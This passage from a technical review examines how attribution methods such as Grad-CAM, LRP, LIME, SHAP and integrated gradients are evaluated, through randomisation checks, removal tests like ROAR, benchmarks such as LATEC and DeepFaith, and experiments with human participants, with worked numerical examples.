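In the second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained new networks to more than 95% accuracy on the shuffled labels. Such a network can only memorise its training images, and it does no better than chance on new ones. Gradient and Grad-CAM maps again changed, but guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as positive evidence.

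Gradient times input and integrated gradients gave mixed results in both tests. The outline of a bird remained visible after several steps of randomisation, and the rank correlation of absolute values stayed high. With signs included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. This difference arises because the methods multiply by the input. Suppose three pixels have values of 8, 4 and 0, and the gradient is (1, −1, 1). The products are 8, −4 and 0. If randomisation changes the gradient to (−1, 1, 1), the products become −8, 4 and 0. The evidence has reversed, but a picture of the magnitudes is the same. Displaying these attributions without signs therefore discards the part that depends most on the network.

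Grad-CAM's success also depended on the measure used. On Inception v3, its SSIM values were among the highest, close to those of guided backpropagation. Large flat areas in its maps may partly explain this, since two nearly uniform patches of similar brightness get a high SSIM.

### Why positive-only rules lose the class

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) found in *When Explanations Lie* that several LRP rules also fail the test. They proved why this happens for rules that pass back only positive shares, such as the alpha-beta rule with α = 1 and β = 0.

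Suppose a network has two outputs, "cat" and "dog", each with a score of 1, and two neurons in every layer below. At each step back, the first neuron passes 70% of its relevance to the first neuron below and 30% to the second. The second neuron passes 40% to the first neuron below and 60% to the second. One explanation starts with all the relevance on "cat", and the other with all of it on "dog".

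| Steps back | Explanation of "cat" | Explanation of "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 0.70, 0.30 | 0.40, 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.61, 0.39 | 0.52, 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.58, 0.42 | 0.56, 0.44 |
| 5 | 0.572, 0.428 | 0.570, 0.430 |

Each layer multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries, which moves the two explanations closer together. The product of many such matrices approaches a matrix of rank one, whose columns are all multiples of one another. Relevance then reaches the pixels in the same proportions whatever enters at the top, so the later layers can only change the total or flip every sign at once.

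The values in every row of the table sum to 1, so checking conservation doesn't reveal the problem. LRP can divide each score exactly and still give "cat" and "dog" the same map.

Negative shares can keep the explanations for "cat" and "dog" distinct. If the first neuron passes on 1.5 and −0.5 times its relevance, and the second passes on −0.5 and 1.5 times, three steps give (4.5, −3.5) for "cat" and (−3.5, 4.5) for "dog". The values also grow, which helps to explain why rules with strong negative shares tend to produce noisy maps.

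Sixt and colleagues measured the effect on 200 images per network. They passed two random sets of relevance values back from the output and checked whether the two sets ended up in the same proportions. The results depended on the LRP rule.

| LRP rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Basic rule in every layer | Explanations stay distinct |
| α = 1, β = 0 | Explanations converge, as the proof predicts |
| α = 2, β = −1 | Explanations still converge |
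| α = 5, β = −4 | Weaker convergence on VGG-16, considerable on ResNet-50 |
| Basic rule in fully connected layers, alpha-beta in convolutional layers | Coarse brightness varies on VGG-16, but fine detail doesn't; explanations still converge on ResNet-50 |

The basic rule does not converge because it equals gradient times input in these networks. The proof covers the gamma rule only as an approximation when γ is large. DeepLIFT does not converge because negative weights let positive and negative relevance affect each other during the backward pass. When Sixt and colleagues removed this mixing, DeepLIFT converged too. Integrated gradients, Grad-CAM and LIME do not have this problem because they use ordinary gradients or only the model's outputs.

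With α = 1 and β = 0, the VGG-16 maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost identical. Sixt and colleagues suggest that few people had noticed this because images in the standard datasets usually contain only one class of object.

This seems to conflict with CLEVR-XAI, where LRP did best with the same setting in every hidden layer, but CLEVR-XAI tested only location. Convergence is slower, or only local, where the connections from different parts of the image do not overlap, so a map can still locate an object even if it doesn't distinguish evidence for one answer from evidence for another.

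### Random noise passes the test

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, defended the methods that had failed. Several of them, including Binder, had helped to invent LRP, but their main objection can be checked from a formula. SSIM contains the factor

(2 × covariance of the two maps + C) / (variance of the first + variance of the second + C)

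where C is a small constant. If two maps have nothing to do with each other, the covariance is zero and the factor is close to zero. A program that ignores the network and prints new random noise each time would therefore pass with an almost perfect result. In a calibration by Adebayo and colleagues, the average SSIM between gradient maps and random noise was 0.00027.

Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which gives them an advantage in this test. When Binder and colleagues instead blurred image regions in order of importance, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did much better than gradient maps, gradient times input and integrated gradients.

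Their second objection is that the randomised network still shares its early layers with the original. If those layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the later layers cannot depend on it, whatever their weights. A correct explanation should therefore leave the lake dark both before and after randomisation. Binder and colleagues kept the first 12 layers of VGG-16, randomised the rest and compared LRP maps. The outlines of a fish and a golf ball remained visible, while the lake and grass stayed largely unmarked. They also argue that channels with large activations tend to keep contributing strongly after randomisation.

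Randomising one layer may not change the output much in networks with skip connections, which carry activations around a layer unchanged. For ResNet-34, the class scores before and after randomisation were often strongly correlated. A faithful explanation of such a network should therefore stay similar to the original explanation.

The test's result also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) placed two objects in each picture and made the label depend on only one of them. It reports that gradient maps and guided backpropagation both marked the correct object and both differed from the maps of a random network, so the test gave no reason to prefer either.

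These objections undermine using the test to rank methods, because lower similarity is not always better and a method can pass by being noisy. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) still uses layer-by-layer randomisation and takes low similarity as a sign that its maps show what the model responds to, though the test can't establish this.

The finding about positive-only rules still holds. The maps for the cat and the spaniel came from the same undamaged network, so neither noise nor leftover early layers can explain why they were almost identical. Shared early layers would make the two maps somewhat alike, but most of the methods that did not converge gave clearly different maps when Sixt and colleagues switched to a random class. Rules that converge are therefore a poor choice for finding out why a network chose one class over another.

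### Why the maps resemble the input

The matrix proof does not cover guided backpropagation, which removes negative values at each ReLU and so is not a fixed matrix product. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) offers a broader explanation by showing that methods that filter out negative terms tend to reconstruct the input image.

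Even a network with one hidden layer shows how this happens. Its input is an image of two pixels with values 1 and 0, and its four hidden neurons have weights of (0.8, 0.6), (0.8, −0.6), (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8). All four neurons are on. The class score adds the outputs of the first two and subtracts those of the others, so it is 0.8 + 0.8 − 0.6 − 0.6 = 0.4. The gradient is (0.4, 0). Guided backpropagation drops the two subtracted neurons and gives (1.6, 0).

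Now reverse all the output weights.

| | Original output weights | Reversed output weights |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| Gradient | (0.4, 0) | (−0.4, 0) |
| Guided backpropagation | (1.6, 0) | (1.2, 0) |
| The same, rescaled | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

The score and gradient change sign, but the rescaled map from guided backpropagation is the image both times. A ReLU neuron is on only if its weights point roughly the same way as the image. Guided backpropagation adds up these neurons' weights without subtracting any, so their differences cancel and the direction they share remains.

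Zheng and colleagues prove that the map of a network with one hidden layer approaches the image if the network has enough neurons and its random weights favour no direction. For deeper networks, they prove a related result under stricter conditions and rely on experiments. On VGG-16, they replaced the ordinary gradient rule with a filtering rule in one layer after another, starting at the top, and the map increasingly resembled the image. The resemblance was stronger with random weights than with trained ones. In a photograph of a bird, the trained network's maps lost the leaves and branches in the background but kept the bird's edges.

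Two experiments by Zheng and colleagues challenge the earlier accounts. When they deleted nearly all the weights in the upper layers instead of randomising them, the maps lost much of their content, so these methods do respond to some changes near the output. This doesn't refute the proof by Sixt and colleagues, which excludes some matrices that deleting so many weights could produce. Zheng and colleagues also sent back only the largest or only the smallest non-zero activations. From the higher layers, both gave the same map, which counts against the idea that large activations are responsible.

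They conclude that such maps show the information a network uses and should not be read as scores for the inputs. To support this, they fed the maps into a small image classifier in place of the original images. When the final layer responded to a map much as it had to the original image, the classifier's prediction for that image was more often correct, so the maps evidently preserve some useful information. But a random network's map resembles the image even more closely, so a map's resemblance to the image is not evidence that the network relied on what the map shows.

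### Do equally accurate networks get similar maps?

Randomisation tests compare a working network with a broken one. Comparing two working networks addresses a different problem, the Rashomon effect, in which several models predict about equally well but use the inputs differently.

Re Depaolini and Hasson looked for this effect in the image-authenticity networks described earlier, using 1,367 pictures and six pretrained networks. The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual ratings, then the same correlation after removing the part explained by image quality. The last two columns show how well the maps from ten retrained versions of each network agreed.

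| Network | Ratings | Ratings, quality removed | Grad-CAM agreement | LIME agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet161 | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| Barlow Twins | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| VGG-19 | 0.56 | 0.03 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| VGG-16 | 0.54 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| ResNet152 | 0.51 | 0.15 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| EfficientNetB3 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.76 |

Grad-CAM maps from different networks were moderately similar at best. Maps from pixel masking, which covers small squares of the image and records the change in the prediction, had correlations near zero, except for 0.35 between the two VGG networks. LIME maps also agreed only weakly.

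The VGG networks show that stable maps can still mislead. Their Grad-CAM maps were almost the same across the ten versions of each network, but the networks were tracking image quality, and once that was accounted for, their predictions had almost no link to authenticity. The stability is also less impressive than it looks, because all ten versions shared the same feature maps.

The weak agreement between networks has several possible causes. LIME's surrogates reproduced only about 44% to 60% of the variation in the networks' outputs, so some of the disagreement may be error. The networks may also have made different predictions, since two sets of predictions can each correlate at about 0.6 with the ratings without correlating with each other. Averaging the predictions of all 60 versions raised the correlation with the ratings to 0.73, above that of any single network. This suggests that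 the networks made different mistakes, in which case their maps would be expected to differ. The study shows that equal accuracy does not guarantee similar explanations, but it does not establish whether identical predictions would.

Differences between models can arise by chance, but Sarpong and Commey note that deliberate manipulation can also make explanations misleading while barely changing the predictions.

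### SHAP and LIME on equally accurate models

Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, checked whether differences between explanations reflect differences between models. They trained 85 models on each of two datasets, Californian house prices (8 features) and wine ratings (11 features). They kept the models whose squared error was within 15% of the best, which left 16 for houses and 27 for wine.

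They then changed single features by a fixed amount in 50 test cases and compared the effects with the SHAP and LIME scores. The table shows how often the models' behavior did not match the scores.

| Expected behaviour | Houses: SHAP, LIME | Wine: SHAP, LIME |
|---|---|---|
| The top feature has more effect than the bottom one | 6%, 6% | 26%, 20% |
| Two models with the same top feature respond to it in the same direction | 1%, 2% | 14%, 14% |
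| Two models with different top features are each more sensitive to their own | 76%, 72% | 66%, too few cases |
| The effects of the top two features are in proportion to their scores | 51%, 33% | 70%, 69% |

The third row is most relevant to the Rashomon effect. SHAP gave two models different top features in 10% of comparisons for houses and 12% for wine. In most of those cases, the models' responses did not differ in the way the explanations implied. Spieker and colleagues conclude that such differences often come from the explanation method.

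LIME's top feature differed in only 3% of comparisons for houses and less than 1% for wine. LIME may have correctly found a dominant feature or hidden real differences between the models. The second explanation is plausible because LIME samples widely, and accurate models can share a broad trend but still differ near a particular case.

An explanation can fail these tests without being wrong. The tests measure the effect of a fixed change from the current value, and Bilodeau and colleagues proved that SHAP scores need not predict that effect.

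The percentages are weak evidence about deep networks. The 85 candidates for each dataset included neural networks, but none was accurate enough to make the final selection, which contained only ensembles of decision trees. Unlike most neural networks, these ensembles respond to a feature in steps, so a small change may have no effect and a slightly larger one a sudden effect. Images also have far more parts than a table with 8 or 11 columns, and neighbouring parts often carry the same information, which gives equally accurate networks more ways to differ. The same check can still be used on deep networks. Before concluding from two different heatmaps that two networks rely on different regions, one can change each region and see whether the networks respond differently.

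## Tests that remove inputs and measure the loss

Researchers usually score attribution methods by removing parts of an input in the order that the attribution ranks them and recording how quickly the model's output falls. This test needs no planted signals or damaged networks, so it works on almost any model and image.

### Deletion and insertion curves

Suppose a picture has four patches and a network gives the picture's class a score of 8. The score is 2 when every patch is hidden. Patch A adds 4, B adds 3, C adds 1 and D subtracts 2, regardless of which other patches are visible. The correct attribution is therefore (4, 3, 1, −2).

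A deletion test removes the patches from the highest score to the lowest. The output goes from 8 to 4, 1, 0 and finally 2. The average of these five values is 3, and a low average is good. An insertion test starts with the blank picture and adds the patches in the same order, which gives 2, 6, 9, 10 and 8. The average is 7, and a high average is good. Samek and colleagues introduced a third summary, the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), which averages the loss:

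AOPC = average over k of [ f(x) − f(x without its k highest-scoring parts) ]

Here it is (0 + 4 + 7 + 8 + 6)/5 = 5, which is the full score minus the deletion average.

| Scores for A, B, C, D | Deletion average | AOPC | Insertion average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 1, −2 (correct) | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| 400, 300, 100, −200 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| 9, 8, 7, 6 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| 4, 3, 1, 2 (signs dropped) | 3.6 | 4.4 | 6.4 |
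| −4, −3, −1, 2 (signs reversed) | 7 | 1 | 3 |

The curves depend only on the order of the scores. Multiplying every score by 100 makes the total wrong but doesn't change the order, so these tests can't be used to check efficiency. In the third row, D even counts as positive evidence, yet the result is still perfect. Signs matter only if they change the order, as they do in the last two rows.

Removing the highest-scoring patches first also leaves the negative evidence in the picture until the end. After three steps, only D is visible, and the output is lower than for a blank picture. Grad-CAM gives D a score of zero, the same as an empty patch, so the order in which they are removed may be random.

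Selvaraju and colleagues used a related check when they introduced Grad-CAM. They ranked patches of an image by how much masking each one changed the class score, then compared that ranking with the heatmap. Over 2,510 images, the average rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation. Grad-CAM did better, but its correlation was still weak. Occlusion is also an imperfect reference, as the example of the bicycle with two wheels showed.

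### Masked pictures and retraining

Masked images are unlike the training data, so the masking itself may change the output, as with LIME's half-erased pictures. *Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2024) limits the problem by masking at most 15% of the pixels. It also cites Tomsett and colleagues, who found that a method's score can change greatly depending on whether the masked pixels are replaced with zeros or with random noise.

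In 2019 Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy called ROAR (remove and retrain). They removed the highest-scoring pixels from every image in the dataset, trained a new network on the altered images and measured its accuracy. The new network was trained on masked images, so they were no longer outside its training distribution. If its accuracy was still high, the attribution method had supposedly missed the important pixels. By this measure, many popular methods did no better than choosing pixels at random.

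Gevaert and colleagues object that ROAR measures which pixels are informative in the data, not which ones the original network used. If a network recognises bicycles only by the front wheel, a perfect map marks the front wheel. When that wheel is removed, a new network can learn to use the back wheel. The shape and position of the masked area can also reveal the class. They therefore left ROAR out of their comparison.

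### How negative scores give away the class

Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, identify another reason for ROAR's poor results, which they call the sign issue. Pixels with negative scores remain in the image after the removal, and they are often highly informative. They may show a feature that the class shares with another class and that is stronger evidence for the other class.

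For example, suppose a dataset has equal numbers of cats and tigers. All the tigers have stripes, and so do 80% of the cats. Stripes are then weak evidence for "tiger", and a classifier using only stripes would be right 60% of the time. In a picture of a tiger, the stripes get a positive score, so ROAR removes them. In a picture of a cat, they get a negative score and stay. A new network trained on the altered images can classify every striped animal as a cat and every other animal as a tiger, and be right 90% of the time. The attribution was correct, but removing pixels according to its signs made the stripes much more informative.

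Cai and colleagues prove that this kind of shared evidence becomes more informative after removal. They add that because signs can reverse between logits and probabilities, even parts of the object that raise its logit can get negative scores.

One proposed change to the test is to remove pixels by absolute value, which takes the stripes out of both kinds of pictures. The other is to keep the highest-scoring pixels, remove the rest and count high accuracy as good. In an example using integrated gradients with 90% of the pixels removed, keeping the top pixels gave an accuracy more than 20% higher than ROAR's removal method did. Removing by absolute value gave the lowest accuracy, 6% below random removal.

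However, keeping the top pixels does not stop the leak. In the example, the tigers now keep their stripes and the cats lose theirs, so any image with stripes must show a tiger. This shortcut made a signed method look worse under ROAR, but here it makes the method look better.

Both changes also have a version that takes less compute because it retrains only the network's final layer. With a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training passes, keeping the top pixels this way is about 100 times as fast as full retraining. The retrained network also stays closer to the original because its other layers don't change.

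### Results for gradient methods

Cai and colleagues repeated ROAR on three small datasets with 90% of the pixels removed. Gradient maps, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients all did worse than random removal. Integrated gradients ranked first on one dataset and last on another. When they kept the top pixels instead, integrated gradients ranked first on all three.

They then combined the two versions that need less computation. For removal rates from 10% to 90%, they plotted accuracy after keeping the top pixels and accuracy after removing pixels by absolute value. The table gives the area between the two curves, so a higher number is better. The first three columns are the small datasets, and the last two are networks trained on ImageNet.

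| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | ResNet-50 | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | 26.0 | −1.4 | −0.4 | 2.8 | −5.0 |
| SmoothGrad | 39.5 | 5.2 | 0.9 | 9.6 | 14.4 |
| Gradient times input | not tested | not tested | not tested | 13.0 | 2.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 72.5 | 20.0 | 21.7 | 21.5 | 3.3 |
| Expected gradients | not tested | not tested | not tested | 20.7 | 15.6 |
| Smoothed integrated gradients | not tested | not tested | not tested | 30.1 | 30.1 |

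Expected gradients averages over many baselines, and the smoothed version of integrated gradients averages over noisy copies of the input.

These results show that ROAR's result was at least partly due to the order of removal. They are weaker evidence that integrated gradients is the better method. Cai and colleagues expected, for theoretical reasons, that it would beat SmoothGrad, and they treat agreement with this expectation as support for their tests. They also filled the removed pixels with the baseline that integrated gradients uses, which suits that method. They did not test LIME, Grad-CAM or LRP.

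On Swin-T, a vision transformer, integrated gradients was hardly better than random. Cai and colleagues suggest that opposing effects may cancel. For f = (x₁ − x₂)², with an input of (1, 1) and a baseline of (0, 0), both inputs matter, but integrated gradients gives each of them zero. They propose averaging over several paths from the baseline to the input, which they think is why smoothing helps. But averaging can't help in this example, because the output is 0 at both points, so any scores that satisfy efficiency and treat the two inputs alike must be zero. This includes Shapley values, which average over paths. Smoothing may improve integrated gradients on Swin-T simply by making the gradients less noisy, since SmoothGrad also did much better than plain gradients there.

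### LATEC: 17 methods and 11 measures of faithfulness

*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) presents LATEC, a benchmark that compares 17 attribution and attention methods. For images, it uses three datasets (ImageNet, retinal scans and aerial photographs) and three networks (ResNet-50, EfficientNet-B0 and the vision transformer DeiT). It ranks the methods on 11 measures of faithfulness, most of which remove or add parts of the input. The table shows some of the ranks, where 1 is best and 17 is worst.

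| Measure | Grad-CAM | LRP | LIME | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, a few pixels at a time | 12 | 11 | 17 | 15 |
| Insertion, a few pixels at a time | 11 | 14 | 17 | 12 |
| Removal of square regions | 10 | 15 | 16 | 3 |
| Removal of superpixels | 3 | 11 | 12 | 5 |
| ROAD (gaps filled from nearby pixels) | 4 | 16 | 10 | 8 |
| Mean of all 11 measures | 8.0 | 12.5 | 14.7 | 9.3 |

Grad-CAM ranks third or twelfth depending on what the test removes, because its coarse map is better suited to tests that remove whole regions than to those that remove single pixels. Occlusion ranks third when the test removes squares, and Klein and colleagues explain that this test does almost the same thing as occlusion itself. LIME, like Grad-CAM, is at a disadvantage in the pixel tests. LATEC's version of LIME gave one score to each square in a fixed grid. The squares were 16 pixels wide, so the test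 had to order the 256 pixels in each one arbitrarily.

The results also depend on what replaces the removed pixels. ROAD is designed to avoid unnatural images, and its rankings correlated negatively with those from the ordinary pixel tests, so making the test fairer in one respect can reverse its result.

Klein and colleagues measured the disagreement by testing, for each method, network and dataset, whether the ranks from different measures varied significantly less than random ranks would. The ranks from the faithfulness measures did so in only 44% of cases on average. The figure was 56% for LIME and Grad-CAM, 22% for LRP and zero for occlusion. LRP's figure is low partly because it ranked first on one measure, which checks whether images with similar maps get the same label. Klein and colleagues warn that this measure hardly works on ImageNet, because a sample of 50 or 100 images from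 1,000 classes contains few with the same label.

DeepLIFT SHAP had the best average rank (4.8), followed by expected gradients (5.9). LRP's results depend on the rules that Klein and colleagues chose. They used the epsilon and gamma rules on the two convolutional networks, where LRP tied for 11th out of 14. On the transformer they used a positive-only rule in every layer, and LRP tied for last. Newer rules such as AttnLRP might do better, but LATEC did not include them.

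Klein and colleagues conclude that rankings usually carry over from one dataset or network to another if the data are similar. Gevaert and colleagues compared methods on eight image datasets and found that results on one did not necessarily hold for another. The two conclusions may differ partly because Gevaert and colleagues' datasets varied more in size, and because an average over 11 measures can hide changes in any one of them. Gevaert and colleagues also found that DeepSHAP (also called DeepLIFT SHAP) did not always beat plain DeepLIFT, which needs less computation. They recommend repeating the tests for each new application.

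### DeepFaith: the same networks, a different order

In *DeepFaith*, Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025) tested 14 existing methods on the same three networks and two of the same datasets to promote their own method, a neural network that learns to produce explanations. Their method came first on every task, which is unsurprising because they trained it to predict the effects of removing inputs and used the tests to select its training examples. Cai and colleagues cite a general warning about this by Wang and Wang (2024), who showed that one can optimise the order of deletion directly and that the result need not reflect how the model works.

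The results for the existing methods are more useful. The table gives each method's average rank over ten measures, where lower is better.

| Images and network | Grad-CAM | LRP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal scans, ResNet-50 | 7.6 | 5.4 | 9.9 |
| Retinal scans, EfficientNet-B0 | 8.2 | 4.5 | 8.1 |
| Retinal scans, DeiT | 8.6 | 12.0 | 12.3 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 7.0 | 4.5 | 8.5 |
| ImageNet, EfficientNet-B0 | 6.6 | 5.0 | 6.6 |
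| ImageNet, DeiT | 11.9 | 10.2 | 10.7 |

LRP ranks above Grad-CAM in five of the six rows, although one of the five is doubtful. The appendix gives the same detailed scores for ImageNet with DeiT as for retinal scans with EfficientNet-B0, and those scores don't match the ranks in the last row. On the convolutional networks, LRP was the best existing method in three of the four tasks. In LATEC, however, Grad-CAM came third on such networks and LRP was near the bottom.

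The size of the scored parts may explain much of this. Guo and colleagues gave each patch of an image one score, while LATEC scored pixels. Klein and colleagues observed that LRP tends to concentrate its scores on very few pixels, which leaves most of the object unmarked. Combining the pixel scores in each patch would hide that weakness. The two benchmarks also used different sets of measures and probably different LRP settings, so neither shows whether LRP is generally more faithful than Grad-CAM.

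### Why deletion and insertion disagree

Even within DeepFaith's results, the order of the three methods depends on the test. On both convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, Grad-CAM ranks first, LRP second and LIME third on deletion, and the order is reversed on insertion.

| Method | ResNet-50: deletion (low is good) | ResNet-50: insertion (high is good) | EfficientNet-B0: deletion | EfficientNet-B0: insertion |
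|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.088 | 0.367 | 0.099 | 0.404 |
| LRP | 0.096 | 0.450 | 0.138 | 0.506 |
| LIME | 0.169 | 0.562 | 0.231 | 0.593 |

The same thing happens with other methods. On ResNet-50, the four existing methods with the worst deletion scores have the four best insertion scores.

Early in a deletion test, the network receives a nearly complete picture with a few holes, while early in an insertion test it receives a few patches on an empty background. If patches interact, the same ranking of patches can score well on one test and poorly on the other. This can happen, for example, when a picture has two wheels and two background patches, and an attribution ranks one wheel first and the other last.

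| What the network needs | Deletion curve | Insertion curve |
|---|---|---|
| Both wheels | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 (best possible) | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 (worst possible) |
| Either wheel | 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 (worst possible) | 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 (best possible) |

Deletion rewards finding a part that the network can't do without, while insertion rewards finding parts that are enough on their own.

The shape of the highlighted area may also contribute. Grad-CAM marks a compact region, so deletion quickly removes the whole object. If the top patches are scattered across the picture, deletion leaves much of the object visible, but insertion soon reveals a rough version of the whole scene. Guo and colleagues gave LIME only 10 samples per image instead of the usual 1,000, so its ranking of patches was probably close to random and its top patches may well have been scattered. They did not report results for a random order,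 which would have shown whether LIME's high insertion scores mean anything.

### Sizes and signs

A removal test can show that one method ranks the parts of an image better than another for a particular network, type of part, replacement for the removed parts, and order of removal. This is useful if the test resembles the intended use. For example, someone who wants to know which region to cover to change a diagnosis can reasonably choose a method that does well in tests that delete regions.

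Checking the sizes of the scores requires comparing them with the changes in output. Sensitivity-n, a measure by Ancona and colleagues, removes random sets of n parts and correlates each set's total score with the fall in output. But the correlation doesn't depend on the scale of the scores. It can also stay the same when signs change, because adding 6 to every score adds 6n to every total. In the four-patch picture, (10, 9, 7, 4) would therefore get the same correlation as (4, 3, 1, −2). The large benchmarks can't test signs either. Klein and colleagues kept only positive scores to compare all methods with Grad-CAM and attention maps, and Guo and colleagues restricted all scores to between 0 and 1.

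Squared errors are stricter than correlations. In 2019 Yeh and colleagues proposed infidelity, which averages the squared difference between the sum of the removed inputs' attribution scores and the change in the model's output. Infidelity depends on the size and sign of the scores, but which attribution has the lowest error depends on the removals included. In the review that contains "good" and "not", removing "good" raises the output by 2, removing "not" raises it by 5 and removing both raises it by 3. The table gives the total squared error for three attributions from earlier sections.

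| Scores for "good", "not" | Error, one word removed | Error, both removed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, −3 (Shapley) | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| −2, −5 (occlusion) | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| −0.67, −3.67 (LIME, middle kernel) | 3.6 | 1.8 | 5.3 |

Occlusion gets a perfect score if the test removes one word at a time, and Shapley values get a perfect score if it removes both words together. LIME has the lowest total error.

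## Experiments with people who use the explanations

An attribution that does well in removal tests may still be of little use to its reader. Experiments with people give participants a task and measure how well they do it with explanations. The papers that introduced LIME, Grad-CAM and SHAP all report experiments with people, but none compares participants who saw explanations with a separate group who did not. Some later studies include such a group, and their results are less favourable.

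### LIME: newsgroups, huskies and wolves

Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether people could choose the better of two text classifiers. One was the newsgroup classifier described earlier, which relied on words such as "Posting" to tell "Christianity" from "atheism". The researchers trained the other on the same posts after removing many such words.

| Classifier | Accuracy on newsgroup posts | Accuracy on new web pages |
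|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Anyone who went by the usual test would choose the wrong classifier. The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, who knew the basics of religion but were not experts in machine learning. They compared the two classifiers' explanations of up to six posts, with up to six words in each explanation, and said which one they thought would do better in the real world. Each version of the experiment had 100 participants.

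Participants generally chose the better classifier. They did so more often with LIME than with a method that removes one word at a time, and more often when the posts covered many of the important words than when the posts were random. But the simpler method also worked, so seeing a list of influential words may matter more than the method used to compute it. The experiment had no group who saw only the posts and the predictions. As a partial substitute, Ribeiro and colleagues cite an earlier study whose participants looked at many of a classifier's mistakes on these newsgroups without noticing the problem.

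In a second experiment, ten workers marked words that the original classifier should ignore. Each worker saw explanations of ten posts, with ten words in each explanation. The researchers retrained the classifier separately for each worker, showed each new version to five more people and then repeated the step once, ending with 250 classifiers. Accuracy on the web pages rose, although the workers had never seen those pages. The process took just under 11 minutes of work per classifier and removed about 200 words. This shows that people without training can use explanations to repair a classifier, at least when its faults are words that are easy to recognise and delete. The experiment doesn't show that they needed LIME, because nobody worked from a plain list of the words that most affected the classifier overall.

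In the third and best-known experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so it learned to detect snow. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions. Eight were correct, but the classifier had mislabeled a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students then saw the same photographs with LIME explanations.

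| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but the researchers built the classifier to fail, and the snow it relied on was visible in the photographs. Nearly half the students suspected that snow was the cue before they saw any explanation. The students also answered the same questions about the same photographs twice, so a second look may account for part of the change.

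### Grad-CAM: naming the object and rating the network

Selvaraju and colleagues used photographs that contained objects of exactly two classes. They made a map for one class at a time and asked 43 Mechanical Turk workers which of the two classes it showed. The workers were right 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44% of the time with guided backpropagation alone.

The 17-point gap between Guided Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation makes the result look stronger than it is, because guessing would give 50% and Guided Grad-CAM is 11 points above that. Guided backpropagation produces nearly the same picture for both classes. A viewer who gives the same answer for both pictures is right once, so the method should score about 50%, and its lower score may be partly due to chance.

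The question was also about the picture rather than the network. A viewer who sees a cat's stripes can answer "cat" without learning anything about how the network works, and a hand-drawn outline of the cat would probably have done better than either method.

In the second experiment, 54 workers compared maps from two networks, VGG-16 and the less accurate AlexNet. Both networks had classified every image correctly, so the workers could judge them only by their maps. They rated the networks on a scale from −2 to 2, where 2 meant that VGG-16 was clearly more reliable. The average rating was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with guided backpropagation.

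So most of the preference for VGG-16 already appeared with guided backpropagation, which had failed the randomisation tests. The workers may have preferred sharper or tidier pictures. With only two networks, it is impossible to tell whether this preference would usually lead people to the more accurate network.

### SHAP: dividing credit in two stories

Lundberg and Lee described two simple situations to Mechanical Turk workers and asked them to divide the credit for each outcome. They did not give the workers explanations to use.

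In the first story, a sickness score is 5 if a patient has only a fever or only a cough, 2 if the patient has both, and 0 if the patient has neither. Thirty people divided the score of 2 between the two symptoms. The symptom that is counted first adds 5 and the other subtracts 3, so each symptom's average contribution, its Shapley value, is 1. In the second story, three men answer 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly, and together they win one dollar for each correct answer by the top scorer. Fifty-two people divided this $5 prize among the men, whose Shapley values are $3, $2 and $0.

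Lundberg and Lee report that people's answers agreed much more closely with SHAP than with LIME or the original DeepLIFT. They show the most common answer for each story but don't say how many people gave it.

The sickness story is weak evidence for Shapley values in particular. The two symptoms are interchangeable, so any method that treats them equally and divides the whole score gives 1 to each. The prize story is a better test because the men's results differ. However, participants had to divide a total in both stories, so the results can't show whether people find explanations more useful when the scores add up.

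Agreement with people is also a doubtful standard for real networks because, as *AttributionLab* (2023) points out, a network may use different features from a person. *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (2021) lists this standard among flawed evaluations. The participants in the two stories at least knew the complete rule. By contrast, Selvaraju and colleagues compared Grad-CAM maps with the places where people looked to answer 1,374 questions about pictures, and found a rank correlation of only 0.136. This could mean that the maps are poor or that the network uses different parts of the pictures.

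### Can people tell when a network is wrong?

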